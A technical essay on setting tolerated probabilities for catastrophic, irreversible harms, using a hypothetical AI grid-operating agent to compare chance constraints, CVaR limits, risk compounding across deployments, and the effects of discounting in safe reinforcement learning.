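# Choosing tolerated violation probabilities for catastrophic and irreversible harms

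## What a tolerated violation probability is

A tolerated violation probability is the largest probability of a particular harm that a safety requirement allows. A violation is an occurrence of that harm. Engineers often write the probability as ε (epsilon), although many machine-learning papers use δ (delta). Researchers who train robots routinely use such requirements, for example that a robot may fall in no more than a stated share of its runs. The same form of requirement can cover irreversible harms that kill many people. Someone must then choose the number, and anyone who chooses a number above zero accepts some chance of the catastrophe.

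### An AI agent that runs a power grid

Suppose an AI agent (software that pursues a goal through a long series of its own actions) runs a regional power grid. It starts and stops generators, opens and closes switches, and decides how much power each line carries. Its owners judge it by the cost and reliability of the supply. The violation in this example is the destruction of enough large transformers, the machines that change voltage between parts of a grid, to leave the region without power for many months.

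Many months is realistic because large transformers are hard to replace. Pereira (2026), in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*, writes that the largest weigh about 400 tons and that manufacturers build only about 1.3 units per design, so a spare from another site will seldom fit. PwC analysts cited in ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) say the wait for a new high-capacity unit can reach four years.

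The agent is still hypothetical. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs, but that uneven or unauditable outputs hold back wider use. Agents that run the whole cycle of grid decisions remain rare, and according to *A-CPES* (2026) the few prototypes work on simulators. Research is moving towards such agents, however. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift from forecasting models to language-model agents that call outside software and coordinate multi-step work. The British research funder ARIA already lists grid balancing in its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* among the domains that need quantitative assurances of safety.

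### The chance constraint and its rivals

A chance constraint tells the agent to perform as well as it can while keeping the probability of a violation at or below ε. In symbols:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\pi}(\text{violation within } T) \le \varepsilon$$

π is a policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. J(π) is its expected performance, and T is the horizon, the period over which violations count. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) states the same requirement in terms of staying safe. The system must remain within a set of safe states at every step up to T, with probability at least 1 − ε. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists grid blackouts among the standard applications.

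The constraint applies to the policy as a whole, before anything has happened, so an agent can satisfy it by choosing at random between a safe option and one that exceeds the limit. Suppose a cheap way of running the grid carries a 1% chance of the violation and an expensive way carries none. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the agent may choose the cheap way with probability 1% and the expensive way otherwise, since 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the draw selects the cheap way, the region faces a 1% risk, which is a hundred times ε. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, allow such randomised policies because they can achieve more under a risk limit than policies without randomness.

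Most research on safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) limits expected cost instead. Two policies for a region with two million electricity customers show how this differs from a chance constraint. Under the first, every customer loses five hours of power each year. Under the second, nobody loses any power in 999 years out of 1,000, and everybody loses 5,000 hours, or about seven months, in the remaining year. The average loss under both is five hours per customer per year, so a limit on the average admits both policies or neither. A chance constraint that defines the violation as a loss of more than 2,000 hours, with ε at 1 in 10,000 per year, admits the first policy and rejects the second. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, prefer chance constraints mainly because a limit on the expectation may leave the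 probability of rare, very costly runs uncontrolled.

Designers can also replace the limit with a penalty that is subtracted from the agent's reward whenever the violation occurs. If the penalty is $100 billion, the agent does better by accepting an additional one-in-a-million chance of a violation whenever doing so saves more than $100,000. The total risk over a year then depends on how many such savings arise, rather than on a limit the designers chose.

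Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for any requirement that is supposed to be non-negotiable. A penalty coefficient fixes a rate of exchange between performance and the restricted quantity, but does not set the level of that quantity. They show that no coefficient works for the problem of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x under a limit. With a coefficient below 1 the solution ignores the limit, and with one above 1 it pushes sin x down to zero and makes performance much worse. They also prefer a stated level for accountability, because other people can check it and dispute it, and will notice if someone raises it. Lowering a coefficient also weakens the requirement, but looks like one more adjustment to the training settings. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences, and somebody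 who could put a monetary value on a months-long blackout might reply that a penalty is more candid, since it at least makes the price explicit.

### What must be fixed before the number means anything

An ε of one in a million has no meaning until whoever sets it also specifies the event, the unit of exposure, the time horizon, and whether ε covers all risk or only the risk that the agent adds.

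Electricity planners in North America face this difficulty with their own standard, which is to limit supply shortfalls to "one day in ten years". *Clarifying the Interpretation and Use of the LOLE Resource Adequacy Metric* (Stephen, Tindemans et al., 2022) traces the rule to counts of days. On average, supply should fall short of demand on one day per decade. When hourly models arrived, many planners converted the day into 24 hours, or 2.4 hours a year. That standard is weaker, because a grid that meets it could have one-hour shortfalls on 24 different days in a decade. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, uses the 2.4-hour reading. The Texas Administrative Code instead allows an average of one event per ten years and separately limits how long an event may last. In a 2026 filing, the Attorney General of Washington still gave both 0.1 events a year and 2.4 hours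 a year as possible meanings of the standard.

For the grid agent, "blackout" is too loose to define the event. The Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG, 2024) points out that damage does not grow in simple proportion to an outage's length and size, and therefore wants planners to distinguish long outages from short ones. A usable definition might be the loss of power to most of the region for more than three months because of destroyed equipment. Any such threshold is crude, since a blackout of eleven weeks would not count.

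The unit of exposure matters more than people tend to expect. The table assumes a constant probability of one in a million per unit and that the units are independent.

| One in a million per … | Units in a year | Probability of a violation within a year |
|---|---|---|
| ten-year deployment | 0.1 | 1 in 10 million |
| year | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
| hour | 8,760 | about 1 in 115 |
| action, at one a minute | 525,600 | about 41% |
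| action, at one a second | 31.5 million | practically certain |

The horizon can be a fixed number of steps, as in the work of Mestres and colleagues, but many learning methods have no fixed end and instead discount each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. Discounting is equivalent to drawing the horizon at random from a geometric distribution, and *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) relies on this equivalence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) accordingly defines its chance constraint as a weighted average over horizons of every length.

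A careless choice of γ can make such a guarantee meaningless. If the agent acts once an hour and γ is 0.99, the average horizon is about 100 hours, or four days. An agent with a one-in-a-million chance of a violation every hour then satisfies a discounted limit of 1 in 10,000, even though its probability of a violation over a full year is about 1 in 115.

A limit on risk must also specify how to treat the baseline, because storms and physical attacks can destroy transformers whoever runs the grid. Suppose the chance of a months-long blackout under human operators is 10 in 10,000 per year (an invented figure), and ε is 1 in 10,000. If the limit covers total risk, an agent that never makes a mistake still fails unless it also prevents nine-tenths of these blackouts. If another agent halves the old risk to 5 in 10,000 but adds 2 in 10,000 through its own errors, the total falls from 10 in 10,000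 to 7. This agent makes the region safer, but it exceeds a limit on either total risk or the risk from its own errors. It passes only if the limit applies to the net change in risk. The formula does not specify which limit to use, and the choice depends partly on what the regulator holds the agent responsible for.

### Harms with no second attempt

Everything so far applies equally to a robot that falls over, but catastrophic and irreversible harms are different, partly because learning from the first failure comes too late to prevent the harm. Reinforcement learning ordinarily depends on failures. The method of Mestres and colleagues can start from an unsafe policy, and the excess over the limit shrinks during training. That is acceptable because they train in simulation and move the finished policy to a humanoid robot or a drone. A grid operator can also use a simulator, but it helps only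 with the kinds of failure its builders thought to include. If the agent's true probability of a violation, p, is far above ε for some other reason, the operator may first learn this from a blackout.

Compensation also fails. A utility can pay its customers for an afternoon without power, but it cannot compensate people who die in a winter without heating or working hospitals, and it probably could not afford to compensate the survivors. The grid can be repaired once new transformers arrive, but the event is classed as irreversible because of the deaths in the meantime.

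The last difference is whether losses average out over time. A utility has many short outages, and good years offset bad ones, so the long-run average is close to what customers experience. After a catastrophe, there may be no later years to offset the loss. An expected payoff does include an unlikely disaster, at its full size multiplied by its probability, so Brázdil and colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that the usual objective of maximizing expected payoff ignores such disasters. A better objection is that an average over many repetitions poorly describes something that can happen only once. Not everyone accepts this objection, since one can hold that expected value is also the right standard for a single choice.

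### A state that is never left

A Markov decision process, the usual model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Brázdil and colleagues represent irreversible catastrophe in this model by failure states that the system can never leave, whatever the agent does.

Now charge a cost of 1 at the moment of entry and 0 at every other time. Wagener and colleagues do this with two states: an entry state, which the system passes through once at a cost of 1, and a final state, where it stays for ever at no further cost. The total cost C of a run is then 1 if the violation happened within the horizon and 0 if it did not. Without discounting, its expectation is

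$$E[C] = 1 \cdot P(\text{violation}) + 0 \cdot \bigl(1 - P(\text{violation})\bigr) = P(\text{violation})$$

For an all-or-nothing harm, then, expected cumulative cost equals the probability of failure, so the two requirements that differed in the example of the two million customers become the same limit of ε. This depends on counting the cost only once. If the model counted every hour of darkness within a calendar year, a violation in early January would add about twelve times as much cost as one in early December, and the expected cost would depend on the blackout's date as well as its probability.

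This also makes the problem easier to solve. Lu and Yi note that expected-cost limits are linear in the right variables, so linear programming can find the best policy when the transition probabilities are known, whereas a chance constraint on an accumulated cost generally lacks that structure. A limit on the probability of a violation that can happen only once is still linear in those variables.

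The model leaves out the size of the harm, so the cost is 1 whether a thousand people die or a million. CVaR, which averages the loss over the worst fraction of outcomes, does take size into account. In Brázdil and colleagues' version of the model, the failure states also yield no further reward, so the catastrophe affects the objective only through lost performance. Any other consideration about the blackout has to be reflected in the choice of ε.

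A limit per hour has to be converted into a limit over decades and across many agents. We also need a basis for choosing the number. Stephen and colleagues, who call the grid's shortfall standard of one day in ten years arbitrary, recall that early writers wanted the standard to follow from the operator's tolerance for risk and a balance of costs and benefits, while later planners mostly took the figure as given. For a blackout that kills thousands, some people will say that only zero is acceptable. And since nobody can observe p directly, we could justify ε well and still not know whether the agent meets it.

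## What a CVaR limit tolerates when the harm is all or nothing

Unlike a chance constraint, a limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of a harm. Designers must choose both the tail fraction α, which is the share of worst outcomes that CVaR averages, and the largest average loss d they will accept. Several research groups now use CVaR to train language models to avoid rare harmful outputs. However, for a catastrophe that happens either in full or not at all, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a limit on the catastrophe's probability.

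### How CVaR counts severity

Suppose a simulator produces 1,000 equally likely years of grid operation, and α is 1%. CVaR is then the average number of deaths in the ten worst years. Under one policy, each of those years has 50 deaths. Under another, nine have 50 deaths and the tenth has 20,000. Both policies satisfy a chance constraint that allows more than 40 deaths in at most 1% of years, but CVaR is 50 under the first policy and 2,045 under the second.

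Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, recommend it for safety analysis because the probability of a harmful outcome need not indicate how severe the outcome is. For a random loss Y, they define it as

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Y) = \inf_{s}\left( s + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, E\bigl[\max(Y - s,\, 0)\bigr] \right)$$

Here s is a trial cut-off, and CVaR is the smallest total that any s gives when it is added to 1/α times the expected loss in excess of s. For the second policy above, the best cut-off is 50 deaths, which gives a CVaR of 50 + 100 × (0.001 × 19,950) = 2,045 deaths. CVaR equals the ordinary expected loss when α is 1, and it never falls as α gets smaller.

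The best cut-off is called value at risk. It is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with probability at most α, so a limit on value at risk is a chance constraint. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, proves that optimising value at risk amounts to preparing for the worst state within a set that holds 1 − α of the probability, where the agent may choose the most favourable such set. States outside the set do not affect the decision, however bad they are, whereas CVaR includes them.

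### The all-or-nothing formula

Now let the loss be L with probability p, and zero otherwise. For a cut-off s between 0 and L, the quantity to minimise is

$$s + \frac{p}{\alpha}(L - s)$$

This is a straight line in s with slope 1 − p/α, and cut-offs outside the range do no better. If p is below α, the line slopes upwards, so the best cut-off is 0 and the result is pL/α. If p is above α, the line slopes downwards, so the best cut-off is L and the result is L. Therefore

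$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha} = L \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{p}{\alpha}\right)$$

A limit d that is smaller than L then requires p ≤ αd/L.

If α = 1%, L = one million deaths and d = 100 deaths, the limit requires p to be at most 0.01 × 100 / 1,000,000, which is one in a million. Designers who set this limit accept a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths. They might think they have held the worst outcomes to about 100 deaths, but no outcome in this model has 100 deaths.

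| Probability of a million deaths | CVaR at α = 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 100 deaths |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 deaths |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 deaths |
| 1% | 1 million deaths |
| 50% | 1 million deaths |

CVaR stops rising once p reaches α, so it is the same for a 1% risk as for a 50% risk. A limit of 100 deaths still excludes both. But if designers train an agent to minimise CVaR, or rank policies by it, cutting the risk from 50% to 2% makes no difference. If the limit d is at least L, it excludes nothing, so a limit of 5,000 deaths allows a policy that is certain to kill 4,000 people.

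In the condition p ≤ αd/L, only the product of α and d matters. For a harm of a million deaths, a tail fraction of 10% with a limit of 10 deaths gives a tolerated probability of one in a million, and so does 0.1% with 1,000 deaths. Written as pL ≤ αd, the condition is a cap on expected deaths, here one death, and no longer gives the tail extra weight. The designers now have to justify two numbers instead of one, and they also need an estimate of L. In return, the tolerated probability falls automatically as the harm grows, to one in ten million for ten million deaths. The formula builds in a further judgement, that tolerance should fall in exact proportion to the size of the harm.

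Real systems also have smaller accidents, and these count toward the CVaR when they fall in the worst 1% of years. Suppose that all the years in that 1% without a catastrophe have 50 deaths from ordinary accidents. Those deaths take up half of the limit of 100, so the tolerated probability of the catastrophe falls to about one in two million. If the operator then improves everyday safety and cuts the 50 deaths to 10, the tolerated probability rises to about 0.9 in a million. Few regulators would want a reduction in ordinary accidents to allow a larger chance of a million deaths. A separate chance constraint on the catastrophe prevents this.

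A better argument for using CVaR even here is that it can allow for error in the estimate of p. Chapman and colleagues give an equivalent definition of CVaR as the highest expected loss that can result from altering the probabilities, provided that no outcome becomes more than 1/α times as likely as before. With α at 1%, this is the expected number of deaths if the estimate of p is too low by a factor of up to 100. People who think their estimate could be too low by roughly that factor have a reason to pick 1%, though they would still have to choose d.

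### Graded harms and fatal thresholds

Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad (2007), in *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints*, argue that the right measure depends on the kind of failure. When a power company cannot meet all of its demand, it matters how much goes unserved and for how long. They call this a quantitative failure and recommend a penalty or a measure such as CVaR. When pressure above some level kills a person, what matters is how likely the pressure is to exceed that level, not by how much. For this "qualitative failure" they want a probability limit, because they see no meaning in averaging values beyond a threshold that is already fatal. They add that the threshold is a technical fact, while the probability is negotiable, and they consider it a weakness of a CVaR constraint that the threshold disappears from it.

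The months-long blackout is a qualitative failure for each person who dies, but the number of deaths in the region could vary enormously with the season and the speed of outside help. Unlike a CVaR limit, a cut-off at three months treats all of these cases alike. The argument for a plain probability limit is therefore strongest when the violation is about as bad as things can get, or when all realistic violations are of similar size.

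Andrieu and colleagues would reserve probability limits for qualitative failures, partly because the decisions that satisfy such limits may not form a convex set, which makes the best one hard to find. That difficulty mostly disappears for a harm that can happen only once, since its probability is linear in the right variables. With CVaR, however, a plan that minimises it as seen from January may no longer do so as seen from July, even if nothing unforeseen has happened, because the outcomes that make up the worst 1% depend on what has happened so far. Chapman and colleagues say that one common answer is to commit to January's plan without revising it. Operators of a power grid may find that hard to accept.

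### Heavy tails and tail fractions near zero

The definition of CVaR requires the expected loss to be finite, but some losses have tails too heavy for that. If the probability of more than x deaths falls no faster than 1/x, and the number of deaths has no upper bound, then the expected loss and CVaR at every α are infinite. No policy could then satisfy a CVaR limit, and CVaR could not rank policies, but a chance constraint would still work.

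The world's population limits the number of deaths, but CVaR then depends heavily on that limit. Suppose the probability of more than x deaths in a year is 1/x, up to a maximum of eight billion. At α = 1%, value at risk is 100 deaths and CVaR is about 1,920. If the maximum were one million deaths instead, CVaR would be about 1,020. Nearly half of the 1,920 comes from events far larger than any in a grid operator's records.

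CVaR is also hard to estimate from samples when the catastrophe is rare. In the example with a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths, the true CVaR is 100. About 90% of runs of 100,000 simulated years contain no catastrophe and give an estimate of zero. A run with exactly one catastrophe gives an estimate of 1,000. No run of that length can produce the correct answer, and any high-confidence guarantee has to allow for this error.

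As α approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss. For an all-or-nothing harm, CVaR equals L once α is below p, so in the limit, a d smaller than L can be met only if p = 0. The choice of α therefore sets a point between limiting the expected loss, at α = 1, and refusing any possibility of the catastrophe, as α approaches zero. Ethical disagreement about whether zero is the only acceptable probability becomes disagreement about which α to choose.

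### Tail measures in language-model training

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of people's preferences scores the outputs and training raises the average score. A variant called Safe RLHF also limits average harmfulness. In both methods, many harmless replies can offset a few terrible ones.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, addressed this by training on only the worst-scoring fraction α of each batch of outputs, after starting with full batches so that the model also learned from its successes. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and also trained GPT-2 to continue online comments without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, GPT-2 reached an average sentiment score of −0.44, compared with −1.16 after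 ordinary RLHF. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 improved the average score over all test reviews from 1.57 to 1.76 but slightly reduced fluency. However, the tail in the first comparison consists of the hardest prompts, so it gives little information about the rarest outputs.

In that method α is fixed during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so users can change α after training. They trained it at values from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured sentiment, toxicity and harmfulness. In the worst fifth of outputs, the average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.46 for the original small model and 0.29 for a version trained at a fixed α of 0.9. With α set to 0.2, the adjustable model averaged 0.105, almost the same as a model trained only at 0.2.

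The choice of α has large effects, but Liu and colleagues say they have not worked out how to choose it and that no field using CVaR seems to have an accepted procedure. People follow regulation or try several values, and studies of energy systems often use 0.1 to 0.01. Liu and colleagues also warn that users could raise α to make a model less cautious, and they recommend restricting users to a validated range in high-stakes applications.

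In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) start from a more demanding criterion, first-order stochastic dominance. Under this criterion, one policy is safer than another if, for every level of cost, it is no more likely to exceed that level. In practice they relax this to a weighted sum of improvements over a reference model at each point of the cost distribution. Different weights correspond to different "spectral" risk measures. CVaR is the one that weights the worst fraction α of outcomes equally and ignores the rest.

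With CVaR weights on the worst 10%, 97% of the model's replies were safe, compared with 93% under Safe RLHF. Equal weights gave 92% and value at risk gave 88%, so the gain depended on the weighting, although both of those results varied considerably between training runs. The CVaR version also had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and gave less helpful replies. It had a small advantage on adversarial requests not used in training, where an AI judge preferred its replies in 29% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 25%, with the rest tied.

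For an all-or-nothing harm, strict dominance requires only that p be no higher than under the reference policy. This avoids having to choose α or d, but it means accepting the reference policy's risk as the standard. The weighted measures add little to this, because when p is very small, each equals the expected loss multiplied by a constant. With the settings Chittepu and colleagues used, the constant is 10 for CVaR, about 3 for their exponential and power weights, and 2 for linear weights. An estimate of a one-in-a-million probability could easily be wrong by a larger factor than any of these.

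### Why levels for toxic text do not carry over

In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a filter that rejects a language model's replies when an automatic toxicity score is too high. They calibrated it so that, with 95% confidence, the CVaR of human-rated toxicity would stay below a target. A second scoring model stood in for the human raters. The tail fractions were 50%, 25% and 10%, and the targets ran from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The filter met these targets on new prompts. By the all-or-nothing formula, even the strictest combination, a tail of 10% with a target of 0.15, would allow a maximally toxic reply in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5% of cases. That rate may be tolerable for insults, but it is far too high for the destruction of a region's transformers.

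Chen and colleagues found a reasonable range for the targets by removing the most toxic 1% to 20% of the model's own replies and calculating the CVaR of the rest, not by deciding how much toxicity people should have to put up with. The tail fractions are also practical for training, because a batch of 200 outputs has 20 in its worst tenth for a model to learn from, but almost certainly no example of a one-in-a-million event.

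The filter could also meet any target by refusing every request, because it counts a refusal as zero toxicity. Many systems lack a safe option like this. If the grid agent refuses to supply power, for example, it causes a blackout.

*Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to conditions that change over time. Its filter becomes stricter or looser after each reply, depending on how the latest loss compares with the target. With a target of 0.1 for the worst 15% of replies, CVaR stayed close to the target even as the experimenters shifted the mix towards more toxic replies. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of past losses, and any excess over the target shrinks as the sequence gets longer. It assumes that losses have a known maximum. Because the filter adjusts only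 after a loss has occurred, the method may be acceptable for a chatbot that gives a few toxic replies, but the adjustment would come too late after an irreversible catastrophe.

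## How small risks add up over time and across deployments

An AI agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of destroying its region's transformers and causing a months-long blackout will probably never do so. But if 1,000 regions each run such an agent for ten years, and the agents fail independently, the chance of at least one such blackout is about 63%. Setting ε for one agent and one year therefore also sets the total risk tolerated across all the agents and years, even if nobody calculates it.

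### The compounding formula

If one exposure carries a probability ε of a violation, the probability of getting through it safely is 1 − ε. Over n independent exposures these probabilities multiply, so

$$P(\text{at least one violation}) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n \approx 1 - e^{-n\varepsilon}$$

While nε is small, the total is close to nε. When n reaches 1/ε, it is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

| Exposures | ε = 1 in 10,000 | ε = 1 in 1 million |
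|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 1 million | practically certain | 63% |

Real exposures are seldom independent or equally risky. A more general formula uses p_t, the probability of a violation in exposure t given that none has happened before:

$$P(\text{no violation in } n \text{ exposures}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_n)$$

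This follows from the chain rule of probability and needs no assumption of independence.

### The ruin argument

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue against tolerating any risk of ruin, meaning a loss from which a system cannot recover, because such risks compound. Someone who survives a tiny "one-off" risk has the same reason to take it again, and if it is repeated endlessly, the probability of ruin is 1. They conclude that society must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

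They reserve this rule for harms that could spread across the world, and they regard the possible harm from nuclear energy as comparatively limited. The rule would probably not cover the loss of one region's grid. They also accept that some risks are practically zero, since the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. The rule therefore needs a threshold between genuine and negligible risks, but they give no number for it.

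Repeated small risks make eventual ruin certain only if exposure never ends and the risk does not shrink fast enough. If no single exposure is certain to end in ruin, there is a chance of surviving forever exactly when the sum of the risks, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …, is finite. With a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, the sum is infinite and eventual ruin is certain. If the risk starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves every year, the sum never exceeds 2 in 10,000.

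Ruin that is certain in the long run may also be very unlikely over any period that people care about. Suppose the risk is 1 in 10,000 in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third, and so on. This sum is infinite too, so ruin is certain, but the total takes more than 10⁴³ years to reach 1%. Even a constant risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to only about 1% over a century. A planner who treats ruin as inevitable at that rate has no basis for preferring it to a risk of 50%.

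Compounding is also slower when the risk reflects doubt about how a system was built. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a system has a hidden flaw, which would give it a 1% chance of a violation each year, and that the system is otherwise safe. The risk in the first year is again 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 years, the total is about 1% instead of 63%, because a system without the flaw never has a violation. In the general formula, p_t falls over time, since each safe year makes the flaw less likely.

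Taleb and colleagues make a stronger argument about how people make decisions. If this year's benefits justify a risk of 1 in 10,000, the same reasoning will justify it next year and in the next region, yet no one ever decides to accept the cumulative risk of 63%. A risk budget prevents this by fixing the total first and then dividing it. But people who have come safely through a century face the same choice as their predecessors did, and they may ask why past risks should reduce the risk they are allowed to take.

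### Dividing a budget

The simplest remedy is to set one limit on the probability of any violation over the whole period. Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, distinguish this joint constraint from a stagewise one, which limits only the probability of a violation at the next step. A grid agent that just meets a stagewise limit of 1 in 10,000 every hour has a 58% chance of a violation within a year. A joint limit of 1 in 10,000 would cap the chance for the whole year at that level.

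Engineers often need a limit for each step all the same, because the agent acts one step at a time. They can get one from the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } A_2 \text{ or} \ldots \text{or } A_n) \le P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \cdots + P(A_n)$$

If each of n steps has a violation probability of at most ε/n, the probability of at least one violation is at most ε, regardless of how the steps depend on one another. For the grid, a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000 divided equally among 8,760 hours gives a limit of about 1 in 88 million per hour.

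This division is barely stricter than necessary when violations are rare and independent, but it can be far too strict when the same failure counts more than once. Mestres and colleagues divide the limit equally among the steps and count every step the agent spends in an unsafe state. If the system never leaves that state, a failure in the first hour of the year would count 8,760 times, and one in the middle of the year about 4,380 times. With a constant hourly risk, the agent would have to be more than 4,000 times safer than ε requires.

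Cordiano and colleagues avoid this by adding two on-off variables to the model. One records whether the system has been safe so far, and the other switches on only at the first violation, so each failure counts once.

The shares need not be equal. A grid operator might give half of the yearly budget to the 100 hours of highest demand, when caution costs most. The limit for each of those hours would then be 1 in 2 million, nearly 90 times looser than for each hour in the rest of the year.

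Equal shares fail when a system has no planned end date, since an infinite number of them would each have to be zero. The shares can shrink instead. Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … adds up to π²/6, a designer can allow

$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

in year t and never exceed ε in total. With ε at 1%, this allows about 1 in 160 in the first year, 1 in 16,000 in the tenth and 1 in 1.6 million in the hundredth. The first ten years use up 94% of the budget. Other schedules spread the risk more evenly, but any schedule with a finite sum must eventually fall below every positive level. The budget does nothing to make the agent safer, so if the technology cannot keep pace, its owners will at some point have to switch it off.

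### Guarantees without an end date

Cordiano and colleagues study the requirement that a system stay safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε. They note that a policy can meet it only if the probability that the first violation comes at time t falls towards zero fast enough for the sum over all t to stay within ε. The same condition answers the ruin argument.

They show that the condition can hold even when disturbances have no maximum size. In their example, the system settles down, and its expected squared distance from a target shrinks by a constant factor at every step. The probability of reaching an unsafe state then shrinks at least as fast, so the sum of these probabilities over all steps is finite. This can happen when disturbances fade over time or weaken as the system nears its target. Storms don't fade or weaken in this way. If they keep arriving at a constant rate and have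 no maximum strength, the probability that any agent keeps a grid's transformers safe for ever is zero.

Cordiano and colleagues' main result is a training method that raises the penalty on violations until the risk of a violation is at most ε. They prove that the method converges to a policy that is optimal and within the limit. The proof assumes that the system's response and the probability of each disturbance are known, that running costs have an upper bound, and that some policy keeps the risk strictly below ε. In practice, they approximate the calculation with neural networks. They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around an obstacle, with ε set to 10%.

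After the first violation, their optimal policy also optimizes only for performance, because no later action can undo the violation. This is harmless if the failure leaves nothing to protect. But a region can rebuild its grid after a blackout, and unless somebody sets a new constraint, the agent has no reason to protect the new transformers.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) covers systems whose disturbances follow an unknown distribution. Each step may fail with probability up to ε, so the chance of getting through K steps safely is at least (1 − ε)^K. The risk stops adding up once the system reaches a set of safe states that it never leaves. If that takes 50 steps and ε is 1 in 10,000, the system stays safe forever with a probability of at least about 99.5%. Restarting a power grid after an outage might have such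 an end point, but day-to-day operation does not.

That guarantee comes from samples, so it holds only with confidence 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that the samples are misleading. These probabilities also add up. Mestres and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy can exceed its limit during training, and the confidence in their bound falls in proportion to the number of updates. For 99% confidence over 10,000 updates, the chance of error at each update must be one in a million. The number of simulated runs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so going from 1% to one in a million takes at most about two and a half times as many runs.

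### Late failures and discounting

Many methods handle an unlimited time horizon by giving later steps less weight. This discounting understates a steady hourly risk, and it can let a system meet the risk limit even if it is certain to fail much later.

Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, constrain the probability of surviving to a random time drawn from a geometric distribution. They describe this as an average over horizons "rather than hard pointwise safety". If the agent acts hourly and γ is 0.999, the average horizon is about 1,000 hours, or six weeks. A policy that is perfectly safe for a year and then certain to destroy the transformers would have a 0.999^8,760 probability of failing before the random time, or about 1.6 in 10,000, so it would pass a limit of 1 in 1,000. Milosevic and colleagues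 designed the method for tasks such as making a simulated body with 90 muscles walk naturally, where neglecting late violations does little damage because a violation means straining a joint or muscle.

Lu and Yi limit the probability that the discounted total cost exceeds a threshold, and they tested this method on a small model power grid with energy storage. An all-or-nothing failure at step t adds γ^t to that cost. With γ at 0.999 and a threshold of 0.01, a failure after about 4,600 hourly steps, or 192 days, adds too little to cross the threshold, so it does not count as a violation even if it is certain to happen. Raising γ delays this point but does not remove it. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) reports that the weight γ^t is practically zero by step 6,000 for every discount factor examined, up to 0.999.

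Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting can weaken their own limit. Over a horizon of N steps, the guaranteed limit rises from ε to κε, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{-k}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.999, κ is only 1.05 for 100 steps. For a year of hourly steps (8,760), κ is about 730, so a stated limit of 1 in 10,000 guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 7.3%. Dividing each step's allowance by κ restores the original limit but makes the agent more cautious. The experiments still used the discount because it worked better in practice.

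Discounting can also change which policy is best. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end. If the discount is steep enough, an agent following the optimal policy moves back and forth forever, even though it could reach the goal. An agent managing a power grid might likewise keep postponing the replacement of an old transformer, because replacing it costs money now and a future failure is heavily discounted.

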